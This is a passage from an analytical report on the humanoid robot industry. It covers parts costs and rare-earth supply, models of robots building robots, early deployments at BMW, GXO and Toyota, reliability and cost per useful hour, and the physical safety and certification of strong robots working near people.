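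Unitree's figures show how easy it is to pick the wrong rate. Its total sales went from 5 to 5,632 in two years, also about ten doublings. The price fell by 12% per doubling, but the production cost fell by less than 2%. Extending the price curve for ten more doublings would give an average price of about 47,000 yuan, well below what a robot costs to make now. The production cost fell faster, by about 7% per doubling, if we count only from 2024, when Unitree was already selling hundreds of robots. That is still far from Todd's 20%, and a single year is too short to establish a trend.

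### What a humanoid's parts cost

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that the parts of a typical humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000. Unitree's average production cost of roughly $8,500 is far lower, but its best-selling robots are small and can carry very little. McKinsey divides the total as follows:

| Parts | Share of parts cost | State of supply |
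|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Motors are plentiful; precise gears, screws and magnets are not |
| Sensors | 10–20% | Cameras are plentiful; force and touch sensors are not |
| Computer and control | 10–15% | Chips are available, but no standard safety-certified system |
| Structure | 5–10% | Likely to move to outside suppliers early |
| Battery | 5–10% | Large suppliers already serve electric cars |

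Hands don't have their own row because they consist mainly of actuators and sensors. Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its latest hands.

Batteries account for at most a tenth of the parts cost, so a cheap humanoid needs cheap actuators. Evidence Engineering puts the current price of a joint at $500 to $2,000. At $500 each, Optimus's 28 body actuators would cost $14,000. The industry's long-term target is $20,000, which would leave $6,000 for the hands and everything else.

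Some parts inside those actuators are hard to make in large numbers. Many robot joints use strain-wave gears, which fit a high gear ratio into a small space by flexing a thin toothed ring. Only a few companies make them, using special tooling and long quality tests. McKinsey considers planetary roller screws, which push with great force in some legs and arms, an even tighter bottleneck because they have few suppliers and few substitutes. Force sensors are also hard to mass-produce because makers have to calibrate them precisely with little automation. The car industry hardly uses such sensors, so it gives their makers almost no help.

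Suppliers won't build large production lines without large orders, but robots will stay too expensive to attract those orders until those lines exist. Adding capacity for precision gears takes 24 to 36 months, according to Evidence Engineering. If demand doubled every six months, it would be 16 to 64 times larger by the time a new plant opened. A gear maker would have to invest heavily based on a forecast, or robot makers would have to design around the shortage.

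Figure seems to be designing its robots to be easier to produce. Its patents describe a humanoid whose 42 actuators come in only seven sizes, so that the company can share tooling and buy parts in bulk. Another patent describes a robot that needs one less motor in its trunk because it bends at the hips instead. Figure has also patented cycloidal gears, which McKinsey considers easier to produce at scale than strain-wave gears. These patents show designs Figure has considered, and it may not build them.

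### Magnets and export controls

The neodymium magnets in robots' motors contain rare-earth metals. China mines about 69% of the world's supply of these metals and has about 90% of the capacity to process them and make magnets, according to McKinsey. After the Chinese government introduced export controls in April 2025, Musk said they had limited Optimus production. Evidence Engineering reports that China later suspended controls, but that the suspension was due to expire on 10 November 2026 unless renewed. In October, magnet supply was still among Tesla's unsolved problems.

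Dysprosium and terbium, the scarcest metals used in magnets, help them withstand heat. Engineers can use 50% to 70% less of these metals by adding them only at the edges of the tiny crystals in a magnet, where they have the most effect. Recycling can recover 85% to 95% of the rare earths in old magnets, but it can't supply a new industry that has few old robots to recycle.

A more radical solution is a motor without permanent magnets. In a synchronous reluctance motor, the stator's magnetic field pulls on a specially shaped steel rotor. The air-conditioner makers Gree, LG and Midea hold many of the patents on these motors. In 2023 Tesla announced rare-earth-free motors for its cars and robots, but Evidence Engineering found no sign of a rare-earth-free motor for Optimus in 82 Tesla patents. Tesla may be keeping the work secret or patenting it as car technology.

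Trade restrictions also affect finished robots. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder* (2026) reports that the United States has banned imports of Chinese humanoids over data security. CNMRA estimates that Chinese makers sold 30% of their humanoids abroad in 2025, and that 30% of those exports went to North America. Chinese makers would therefore lose at most about 9% of their sales to a US ban, and American customers would lose access to the cheapest robots.

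### Robots that build robots

All the growth rates so far assume that people do most of the work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that output could grow much faster once robots can replace them. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI will eventually do any mental work a person can, at a competitive cost. He thinks that such an AI could also control machines, that robot hardware is already good enough, and that robot labour would be cheap. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in about six weeks.

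At present, there is little point in doubling the number of factories because nobody would be available to staff the new ones. If factories could also make their workers, the economy could reinvest most of its output. A simple model shows how much this matters. The doubling time in years is

T = ln 2 / (s·a − d)

- a is yearly output divided by the value of all machines and buildings.
- s is the share of output that goes into new ones.
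- d is the share that wears out each year.

If a is 0.8 and d is 0.1, an economy that reinvests a fifth of its output doubles in about 12 years, and one that reinvests all of it doubles in about a year.

Binder's own calculation is far more detailed. It uses 2017 US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to work out the fastest rate at which they could all grow together without human labour. At that rate, production would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Growth would be slower at first because there are so few robots and machine tools. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

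Binder argues that even large increases in mining costs would hardly slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. A new mine can take well over a decade to find, assess and build, but a long construction time doesn't determine how quickly the economy can double. If a mine takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, companies can start enough mines at once to supply an economy eight times larger. That works for known deposits, but robots would still have to find new ones.

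Keeping robots in repair is a harder problem. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing without any human labour. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, partly because of repairs. He asks what happens if a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week. Binder says that robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times more expensive would barely matter. But a robot that lasts a week instead of three years costs about 150 times more per hour of work, so poor durability could still invalidate Binder's argument.

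Chip factories depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine working. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart it. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this work because the work is so profitable, and she expects future systems to learn the rest by trial and error.

Binder and Lee also disagree about the last few jobs that robots can't do. Binder argues that if people were needed for one task in 20, production could still grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. Lee points out that those tasks are scattered around the world, so a spare worker in Ohio can't fill a job at a mine in Chile.

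Demand is a more immediate limit. Todd imagines car factories switching to making robots, as they switched to making aircraft and tanks in the Second World War. The world's carmakers turn about 135 billion kilograms of material into cars each year. If they were half as efficient at making 80-kilogram robots, they could produce roughly 850 million a year. But they would switch only if robots could replace workers, and Todd expects lower demand if the robots perform badly. Handling enough metal also doesn't mean a car plant can make robot parts such as strain-wave gears.

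For the same reason, Gajewski's forecast of robots that assemble other robots by late 2028 would not by itself cause explosive growth in production. Evidence Engineering says a humanoid takes 40 to 60 hours to assemble. At $30 an hour, assembly costs at most $1,800, while the parts of a typical machine cost at least $30,000. Most of the work that robots would have to take over happens at the companies that make those parts and at their suppliers.

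### Production figures to watch in 2027 and 2028

If shipments keep doubling every six months, they would rise from 54,000 humanoids in 2026 to about 216,000 in 2027 and 860,000 in 2028. If they instead grow just fast enough to reach half a million in 2030, they would be about 94,000 in 2027 and 165,000 in 2028. The gap is large enough that we should be able to tell which path the industry is on, even though research firms' figures disagree.

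The higher path would favour the learning-first view, especially if Tesla came close to 20,000 robots a week and the same models sold to many kinds of customer. The best evidence for the body-first view would be a growing backlog of orders while prices rose for screws, gears and replacement hands. If sales fell short and factories sat idle, as may have happened at Leju, that would instead suggest that the robots weren't useful enough. Under the narrow-use-first view, we would expect growth closer to the lower path, much of it in simple wheeled models that each do one kind of job.

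To see whether robots are starting to build more robots, Cotra would map every stage of AI and robot production and count the people each stage still needs. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easily owners can repair them. If robots built a new gear factory and had it running in one year instead of three, that would be much stronger evidence than a fall in assembly time at Tesla from 50 hours to 5.

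## Can robots do paid work reliably?

Few of the humanoids sold so far work in factories, warehouses or homes. According to the Counterpoint figures in the Hindustan Times article, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. That leaves fewer than 9,000 of about 22,000 robots for everything else. Entertainment is paid work too, but a robot that falls over while dancing can start again at the next show, while one that stops on a production line can hold up every machine after it.

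In industry, the best-documented humanoids move parts or boxes along known routes, and most of these projects are small:

| Robot and place | Work | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW in Spartanburg, US | Loading sheet metal for welding | Two robots, about 1,250 hours | Finished in 2025 |
| Figure 03, same plant | Sorting parts into order | Not given | Announced in June 2026 |
| AEON, BMW in Leipzig, Germany | Battery assembly and making components | Pilot project | Pilot phase planned from summer 2026 |
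| Digit, GXO warehouse in Georgia, US | Moving plastic totes | Over 100,000 totes | Since June 2024 |
| Digit, Toyota in Woodstock, Canada | Supplying parts to assembly lines | Seven leased robots | Planned from April 2026 |
| Apollo, GXO warehouses | Picking, packing and moving totes | Up to 1,000 robots over four years | Trials from 2027 |
| NEO, US homes | Household chores | Pre-orders | First deliveries planned for 2026 |

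### At BMW, GXO and Toyota

BMW described its first humanoid robot more modestly than the robot's maker, Figure, did. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that only one robot worked at a time, and that it was practising outside production hours. By early April, one robot was working in live production, on a single task.

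BMW Group later reported that Figure 02 had moved more than 90,000 parts over ten months and helped produce more than 30,000 cars. The robot placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for an ordinary industrial robot to weld. BMW chose this part of the factory because it was already highly automated and the staff had experience with new machines. The company also added barriers and partitions and improved the 5G coverage, according to Market Business News.

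Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists three targets. The robot had to complete each cycle in 84 seconds, load all three parts correctly more than 99% of the time, and get through a shift without anyone pausing or resetting it. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) points out that Figure didn't share data on whether the robots met them.

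The robot averaged 150 seconds per load, since 90,000 parts at three per load make 30,000 loads in 1,250 hours. That is much slower than the target, but the robot may have spent a lot of the time waiting for the line. We can't tell from the totals how accurate it was or how often a person had to step in.

BMW invited Figure back, which is a better sign than either company's praise for the pilot. BMW Group (2026) describes a harder job for Figure 03. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to place them on a trolley in the order workers will need them. BMW says this job is common in car factories, so a robot that could do it well would have plenty of work.

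Agility's Digit has a longer commercial record. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) says Digit took totes off mobile robots, put them on a conveyor and stacked others on the floor. It started in June 2024 and had moved more than 100,000 totes by November 2025, an average of about 280 per working day. A person moving one a minute would move 280 in under five hours. In October 2026, Agility Robotics (2026) still gave the total as "more than 100,000", so we can't tell how many totes Digit moved there in the year after November 2025. But GXO has agreed to use it at two more sites from early 2027.

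Toyota's Canadian subsidiary also went from a trial to a paid contract, agreeing to lease seven Digits after trying three for a year, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Toyota Canada will Deploy Agility’s Digit at Ontario Plant*. The robots' job is to walk the aisles, pick up bins of components and prepare them for workers (The Logic, 2026). Toyota's local president told Inside Logistics that the company had evaluated several robots before choosing Digit (*Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada signs deal to deploy humanoid robots in facilities*).

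Agility's accounts show that this business is still small. da Costa's *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street* reports revenue of about $1.78 million in 2025, 64% of it from related parties. One investor's purchase of five robots reportedly made up more than half of the total. According to *Производитель гуманоидных роботов Agility Robotics выходит на Nasdaq* (2026), Agility lost $2.7 million on its sales before research costs, which means it spent about $2.50 for each dollar of revenue.

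The same Russian article says one customer has ordered more than 1,000 of the next model, Digit 5, for over $300 million, payable over three years. The order depends on Agility delivering on time and meeting the specification. GXO's plan for Apollo, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, is also conditional. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) says each use must first meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations.

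### Why 99% may not be enough

Suppose a job has n steps, the robot succeeds at each with probability p, and one failure ruins the job. If the failures are independent, the chance of finishing is

P = pⁿ

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A robot can do well in a short demonstration and still be useless for a long job, because each extra step is another chance to fail. Even with a 99.9% success rate per step, which would be an excellent laboratory result, a robot has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a failure.

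The calculation is too pessimistic if the robot can correct its own mistakes. If it fails at 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those failures, only 0.1% of steps go wrong. Learning to recover can therefore help as much as cutting errors tenfold. Retrying won't help much if the gripper is worn, because the second attempt will probably fail in the same way.

Figure's targets for the BMW job show how demanding a shift can be. At 150 seconds per load, a robot must complete 240 loads in a ten-hour shift. If it got 99% of them right, it would fail two or three times per shift. To meet the target of no interventions, it would have to fix nearly all of those mistakes itself. If it couldn't fix them, it would need to get about 99.96% of loads right to finish nine out of ten shifts without a failure.

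How long a failure lasts matters as much as how often it happens. The share of time a machine is available is

A = T / (T + R)

where T is the average working time between failures and R is the average time to repair one. If a robot fails once in 100 loads, T is about 250 minutes. If someone can reset it in 5 minutes, it is available 98% of the time, but if the repair takes an hour, that drops to 81%. Ten robots in a row, each available 98% of the time, would all be running only 82% of the time. A stock of finished parts between stations would prevent some of the delays. McKinsey recommends joints or whole limbs that workers can swap quickly, which would reduce R without making the parts last any longer.

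Charging also takes time, but managers can plan for it. According to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and charges in 9, while Digit 4 works two minutes for each minute of charging. To keep ten robots working, a customer would need 15 Digit 4s but only 11 Digit 5s. If the claim is right, Digit 5 could cover a full shift despite its short running time.

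Companies also count failures differently. At BMW, a load with two correct parts out of three counted as a failure, and a person resetting the robot counted as an intervention. Agility's tote total includes only successful moves, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it. Remote help also makes failures harder to count. If an operator takes 20 seconds to guide a robot's hand to a box, the robot has failed to work alone, but the customer may still get the box on time.

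### The cost of a useful hour

To compare a robot with a worker, we need the cost of the work that a person would do in an hour:

c = [(P/L + M) / (H·u) + h·w] / s

- P is the purchase price, and L is the robot's life in years.
- M is the yearly cost of maintenance, including electricity and software.
- H is the number of hours a year for which the owner schedules the robot.
- u is its uptime, the share of those hours in which it actually works.
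- h is the share of its working time in which it needs a remote person, and w is that person's hourly cost.
- s is the robot's speed compared with a person's.

For example, a $100,000 robot that lasts five years and needs $20,000 of maintenance a year costs $40,000 a year. If it is scheduled for two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year, or 4,000 hours, and works 80% of that time, it costs $12.50 per working hour. A remote helper who costs $30 an hour and is needed for 10% of the working time adds $3, for a total of $15.50. If the robot works at half a person's speed, it takes two hours to do what a person does in one, so that work costs $31, close to the cost of a $30-an-hour worker.

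Making each input twice as bad shows which ones matter most:

| Change | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|
| None | $31 |
| Remote help doubles to 20% of working time | $37 |
| Price doubles, or life halves | $43.50 |
| Maintenance cost doubles | $43.50 |
| Uptime halves to 40% | $56 |
| Speed halves to a quarter of a person's | $62 |

Speed and uptime matter most in this example. Halving the robot's price would save only $6.25 per useful hour, and even if the robot were free, each useful hour would still cost $18.50. This supports McKinsey's ranking of uptime above price. Speed deserves as much attention as uptime, because Epoch AI gives a range of a third to a tenth of human speed, which is slower than this example assumes.

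The planned price of Digit 5 leads to a similar conclusion. Agility's forecasts use an illustrative rate of $8,500 a month, or $102,000 a year, according to The Robot Report. *Diving into Agility Robotics' debut filings* (Sankar, 2026) notes that this price determines how much the robot has to work before it costs less than hiring someone. If a worker costs $30 an hour, the robot must do as much in a year as the worker would in 3,400 hours to break even. At human speed, that takes nearly 14 hours on each of 250 working days. At half speed, it takes more than 18 hours every day of the year, which is just possible if Digit 5 can work for over 20 hours a day, as Agility claims.

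A warehouse that closes at night therefore has little reason to lease Agility's Digit robot unless it can't find workers or expects to reduce injuries. Leasing protects the customer from some of the risk because Agility still owns the robot. If Digit wears out after two years instead of five, Agility has to replace it. Sankar adds that Agility must finance the robots before it receives the lease fees.

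### When a person helps from afar

Remote help adds little to the cost in the table because the robot needs it only 10% of the time. If a $30-an-hour operator had to control the robot constantly, the cost per useful hour would rise from $31 to $85. With a $5-an-hour operator, a robot with no autonomy would cost $35 per useful hour, only $4 more than one that works alone 90% of the time and uses a $30-an-hour operator for the rest. This assumes that the robot is equally fast under remote control, which may not be true.

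This helps explain why some delivery companies use remote operators in low-wage countries. It also makes robot sales weak evidence for the learning-first view unless we know how many hours of remote help each robot receives.

If each robot needs help 10% of the time, one operator can't look after ten of them without delays. Assuming the requests are independent, two or more robots will need help at once about 26% of the time, and at least one will have to wait. With five robots per operator, this happens about 8% of the time. Larger companies have an advantage because they can pool their operators. For 100 robots, 15 operators would be too few only about 4% of the time, although each would cover nearly seven robots. But if a software fault stopped the whole fleet at once, 15 operators would be far too few.

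The Californian company 1X offers its home robot, NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Market Business News reports that NEO will have only basic autonomy at first, and that owners can schedule a remote expert for unfamiliar or complicated chores. At one hour of use a day, the subscription costs about $16 an hour. If NEO worked at a third of a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost about $49, and failed chores would raise that further.

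Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour to clean homes with a humanoid. Its rival Asimov charges as little as $10 an hour, after a free first visit, for human cleaners who wear sensors. Asimov can charge so little partly because it wants the sensor recordings, so its price doesn't reflect the full cost of a cleaner. Still, a customer who just wants a clean home has little reason to choose the robot yet.

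### Legs, wheels, hands and grippers

Legs are useful when a robot has to climb stairs, step over things or stand in a small space. But Frey and colleagues warn that a humanoid has to keep balancing to stay upright, which makes both walking and handling objects harder. McKinsey sees an advantage for the human shape in older buildings designed for people and in inspections that involve stairs and catwalks.

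The job at BMW doesn't seem to need legs. Figure estimates that its robot took over 1.2 million steps and covered more than 200 miles, walking between a parts rack and a welding cell. That is about 40 steps and 11 metres per load. A wheeled robot could probably have done the job with less energy, if it had room to turn. BMW already uses automated transport robots for almost all deliveries to the line in that part of the factory. In Leipzig, it is testing AEON, a robot that moves on wheels.

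On the other hand, GXO and Toyota are paying for Digit, a robot with legs. Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde* reports that Digit 5 can reach 2.2 metres high and fits aisles and shelves built for people. But customers may also have chosen Digit because Agility could supply and support it, so its contracts don't prove that legs are better than wheels. A good test would be to have a wheeled robot handle the same totes in the same aisles for a year and compare the cost per tote.

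The case for simple hands is stronger. Digit 5 can change its own gripper, which lets it switch from moving totes to loading machines. AEON can also carry different hands, grippers or scanning tools. At BMW, Figure 02's hardware failed most often in the forearm, which had to fit three degrees of freedom and their electronics into a tight space and was hard to keep cool. For its next robot, Figure removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist.

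Fingers could still be worth the trouble for Figure 03's sorting job if the parts vary so much that changing grippers would take too long. They may also be useful in homes, where a robot might have to handle a sock, a plate and a door handle within a minute.

### Whose work changes first

The robots in these projects do the work of people who carry parts and boxes in factories and warehouses. That suggests these workers will be affected first, but it isn't evidence that they have lost jobs or pay. Agility's chief business officer told The Logic that Digit is for repetitive, physical work with large labour shortages, and BMW says it wants to relieve employees of tiring tasks. Both companies have an interest in presenting the robots this way. To check their claims, we would need data on staffing, vacancies, wages and injuries at these sites before and after the robots arrived, and at similar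 sites without robots.

Companies install far more conventional industrial robots than humanoids. Market Business News cites IFR figures showing more than 600,000 installations in 2025, at least 30 times most estimates of humanoid shipments. Any study of how humanoids affect jobs would have to separate their effects from those of conventional robots.

So far, humanoids have probably changed more people's work through demand for training data than by doing the work themselves. More than 90,000 people a week contribute to Figure's data collection, while Digit works at nine customer sites. Asimov pays people to wear sensors during their normal workday, and sometimes offers to cover their entire salary. If learning-first companies are right, some of these workers are helping to train machines that could later do their jobs.

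Forecasts for warehouses are more speculative. If GXO used 1,000 Apollos with the speed and hours in the cost example, they would do the work of about 800 full-time people, or about 0.5% of its workforce of more than 150,000. Agility hopes to have up to 25,000 robots in service by 2035, which would do the work of about 20,000 people on the same assumptions. Tesla would build that many robots in nine days at Musk's target rate. The effect would be much larger if the robots were faster and worked around the clock.

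Care workers will probably be affected later. Market Business News describes a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots in elderly care, which found benefits for depression and quality of life but raised concerns about safety and usability. The studies covered many kinds of robot, including some for companionship, so they don't show that a humanoid can safely lift or wash someone. Cleaners may face competition sooner, though Tau's robot, at $60 an hour, isn't yet much of a threat. If cheap remote control improves faster than autonomy, some warehouse and cleaning jobs may move to operators in other countries instead of disappearing.

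## Can strong robots be safe near people?

A robot strong enough to lift a heavy box can seriously injure someone, and if it walks on two legs, switching it off can make it fall on them. This is why Agility's earlier Digit humanoids had to work behind barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company designed the new Digit 5 to work without barriers by stopping or sitting down when someone comes close. The first customers should get it in the first half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well this works in a busy warehouse.

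### How a robot can injure someone

When a moving robot hits a person, the energy of the blow is ½mv², where m is the moving mass and v is its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. A 70-kilogram robot that walks into someone at 1 metre a second has 35 joules of kinetic energy. Fast arms can do more damage. Mantis Robotics (2026) sells a fixed arm that moves at up to 10 metres a second and carries up to 5 kilograms. At that speed, a 5-kilogram load would have 250 joules.

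A robot can crush someone even when it moves slowly. An arm that traps a person against a wall can keep pushing with the full torque of its joints, and the gap at its elbow can close on a finger. Stopping the robot may not help, because a joint that locks in place keeps the person trapped.

A robot can also fall on someone. The energy it releases is its mass times the acceleration due to gravity times the drop in its centre of mass. For a 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, that is

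E = 70 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules

This is about 16 times the energy of the same robot walking into someone. The floor and the robot's own frame would absorb some of it, but in the worst case, a person's body would absorb it all. If that happened over 5 centimetres, the average force would be 11,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a small car.

A 2 kWh battery holds 7.2 megajoules (2,000 watts × 3,600 seconds), about 13,000 times the energy released in the fall and enough to bring 21 litres of tap water to the boil. Damage or overheating can start a reaction in one cell that heats the next, and the burning materials add more energy. An emergency stop can disconnect the motors but can't stop a reaction inside a cell. McKinsey warns that higher-energy batteries increase this risk and need more protection and monitoring, while safer chemistries store less energy. A robot that runs longer between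 charges may therefore be harder to approve for work near people.

### Accidents and legal claims so far

In July 2026, humanoid makers said they knew of no one their robots had killed or seriously hurt, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. This is only mildly reassuring, because the makers have an interest in saying so and few humanoids have worked close to people for long.

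News of two less serious accidents spread widely online. Kikar HaShabbat's *הוול סטריט ג'ורנל*, an Israeli news report, says a humanoid kicked a child during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China. The show stopped at once, and officials said the child was not seriously hurt. At a restaurant in California, a robot went out of control, hit a table and sent dishes and food flying towards the diners.

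Older industrial machines have killed people. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins with a death on 25 January 1979 at a Ford factory in Michigan, where Litton Industries machines picked parts from shelves. A legal claim over the death ended in a settlement.

In November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety sued the company in a US federal court. He alleged that Figure had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

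### Why an emergency stop can make a robot fall

The standard way to make a fixed robot arm safe is to cut its power. Brakes then clamp the joints, and the arm stays where it is because its base is bolted to the floor. This method is very reliable because it only requires opening a switch.

A two-legged robot stays upright through constant powered corrections, so without power it topples in about a second. As it falls, it can hit anyone within its own height, or further away if its arms are raised. Digit 5 can reach 2.2 metres up, so it could hit people anywhere in a circle of about 15 square metres around it. It weighs 129 kilograms, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. A fall that lowered its centre of mass by 0.8 metres would release about 1,000 joules, not counting any load it was carrying.

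Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company learned part of this from experience with its robot Digit. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if the two lost contact. Next, the company put a safety controller on board, a simple industrial computer that can intervene if the main software fails or makes a bad decision.

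Agility also gave Digit a category 1 stop, in which the motors keep their power while the machine slows down and lose it only afterwards, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that a category 1 stop lets Digit come to rest without falling over. This protects people when somebody presses the stop button, but it requires a working battery, leg motors and balance software, so it may not protect them if a knee breaks.

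Digit's safety controller meets "performance level d", which allows a dangerous failure once every 1 to 10 million hours. For 10,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year, that would mean between 4 and 40 failures a year. Most would probably hurt nobody, because a failure can cause injury only if it happens when someone needs the safety function. The rating covers only faults in the safety system, so a robot can meet it and still fail to recognise a worker kneeling behind a pallet.

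### Crouching, wheels and distance

If a robot can't safely switch off while standing, it can lower itself first. A 70-kilogram robot that took two seconds to lower its centre of mass by 0.8 metres would get rid of the same 550 joules at only 275 watts. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* describes how Digit 5 moves aside or waits when it detects someone at a distance, and may fold its legs and sit if they come very close. If a joint stops responding in the 80-kilogram humanoid made by the German company Neura Robotics, the robot first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like a demolished building, Neura's founder told the Wall Street Journal in the article that Mint republished. This is less gentle than a controlled descent, but the robot should land where it was standing.

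A wide, wheeled base avoids most of the problem because it needs no power to stay upright. The robot tips over only when its centre of mass moves past the edge of the base. If the base extends 30 centimetres from the centre and the centre of mass is 1 metre up, the robot tips when it leans 17 degrees. Lowering the centre of mass to 50 centimetres, by putting a heavy battery in the base, raises that angle to 31 degrees. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in the base for this reason, and its co-founder says its robot "will not fall".

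That is probably too confident for a robot with long arms. If a 70-kilogram robot held a 20-kilogram box 80 centimetres in front of it, the combined centre of mass would move forward 18 centimetres, more than halfway to the edge. A wheeled base also doesn't stop a robot from running into people.

Another approach is to keep the robot far enough away that it can always become safe before someone reaches it. The distance it needs is roughly

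S = v_p(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + b + c

- v_p is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's, as they approach each other.
- t_r is the time the robot takes to detect the person and react.
- t_s is the time it then needs to reach a safe state.
- b is its braking distance.
- c is a margin for errors in the sensors.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot at 1. The robot reacts in 0.2 seconds, then takes another 0.8 seconds and 0.4 metres to stop. With a margin of 0.3 metres, it needs to start reacting when the person is 2.5 metres away. If it also has to sit down, and stopping and sitting together take 2 seconds, the distance grows to 4.4 metres. A robot that sat down whenever someone came within 4.4 metres would get little done in a busy aisle, so it makes sense for Digit 5 to try moving aside first.

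The Mantis arm shows that an outside certifier will accept sensors in place of a fence. Mantis says the testing company SGS has certified its arm as safe, and that it is the first high-speed industrial arm to be certified without a fence. The arm slows down when its sensors detect something nearby. But it is bolted in place, so it doesn't have to keep its balance as it slows.

Designers can also allow contact but limit the robot's speed and force so that the contact does little harm. ISO has published force and pressure limits for robot arms that share a workspace with people, and has moved them into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, according to the website Humanoid Liability. Limiting how hard an arm pushes doesn't limit the impact if the whole robot falls on someone.

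### Weak robots and distant robots

Sprout, a humanoid built by Fauna Robotics, relies on its small size and low strength for safety. The Fauna Robotics Team's *Fauna Sprout* (2026) describes soft panels, few places to catch a finger, joints that yield when pushed and conservative torque limits. A separate safety processor watches for obstacles and enforces limits even if the main software fails. Agility has taken the opposite approach with Digit 5, which can lift a load as heavy as Sprout.

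| | Sprout | Digit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.07 metres | 1.81 metres |
| Weight | 22.7 kilograms | 129 kilograms |
| Energy released in a fall | about 105 joules | about 1,000 joules |
| Main protection | Low weight, soft covers, weak joints | Detects people, then moves away, stops or sits |
| Work ruled out | Heavy lifting, high shelves, firm gripping | Handing things over, shared lifting, personal care |

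The fall energies are based on each robot's centre of mass dropping by about 44% of its height. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and materials, weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it releases 16 times the energy.

Fauna limits the force at Sprout's fingertips to 12 newtons in software, so the limit protects people only as long as that software works. If friction is the same as for the bottle in the section on hands, a two-finger grip at that limit can hold about 1.2 kilograms when the object is dry, but only about half a kilogram when it is wet. That is enough for toys, socks and most cups, but not for a full saucepan. Sprout is also too short to reach a high kitchen cupboard.

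Digit 5 can do heavier work, but only at a safe distance from people. Agility calls it "cooperative safety" when a robot keeps this distance in a space it shares with people without barriers. Melonee Wise, then at Agility, told Tech Briefs that in "collaborative" work, a person and a robot can hold the same object at the same time. She said no humanoid at that time was even cooperatively safe.

Even this weaker kind of safety is commercially important. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't wall off a 10-by-20-foot area for each of 150 robots. Together, those enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres.

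Personal care is the hardest case because it requires both strength and contact. Lifting a 70-kilogram person takes nearly 700 newtons, and the robot has to hold them close while lifting. This rules out robots as weak as Sprout, as well as robots that must keep their distance from people. Brooks's forecast that robots won't provide such care before 2028 will therefore probably hold.

Some jobs need less strength than they seem to. Cobot, a Californian company, makes wheeled robots that push carts through hospitals at walking speed. Because the floor carries the weight, keeping a 100-kilogram cart with good wheels rolling on a smooth floor may take only about 20 newtons. Strong robots are easier to justify in places that are dangerous for people. Noble Machines is developing a two-legged robot for mines and construction sites, and argues that keeping people away from toxic chemicals and heavy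 machinery is itself a safety benefit.

### Why learned policies are hard to certify

Conventional industrial robots follow fixed rules, so an engineer can list what the machine should do and check that it does. Nobody can write such a list for a policy that reacts to camera images. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so no test programme can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Inspecting the policy's parameters doesn't help much either, because engineers can't tell from them what the robot will do in a situation it hasn't met.

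Testing could show that dangerous failures are rare, but it would take millions of hours. If a robot works for N hours without a dangerous failure, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/N per hour. To show a rate below one per million hours, a company would need 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is a year's work for 750 robots at 4,000 hours each. Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours with Digit. Even if none included a dangerous failure, they would only show a rate below about one per 22,000 hours, and the robots spent those hours behind barriers. Retraining a robot's control policy can also change how the robot behaves, so some of the testing would have to be repeated.

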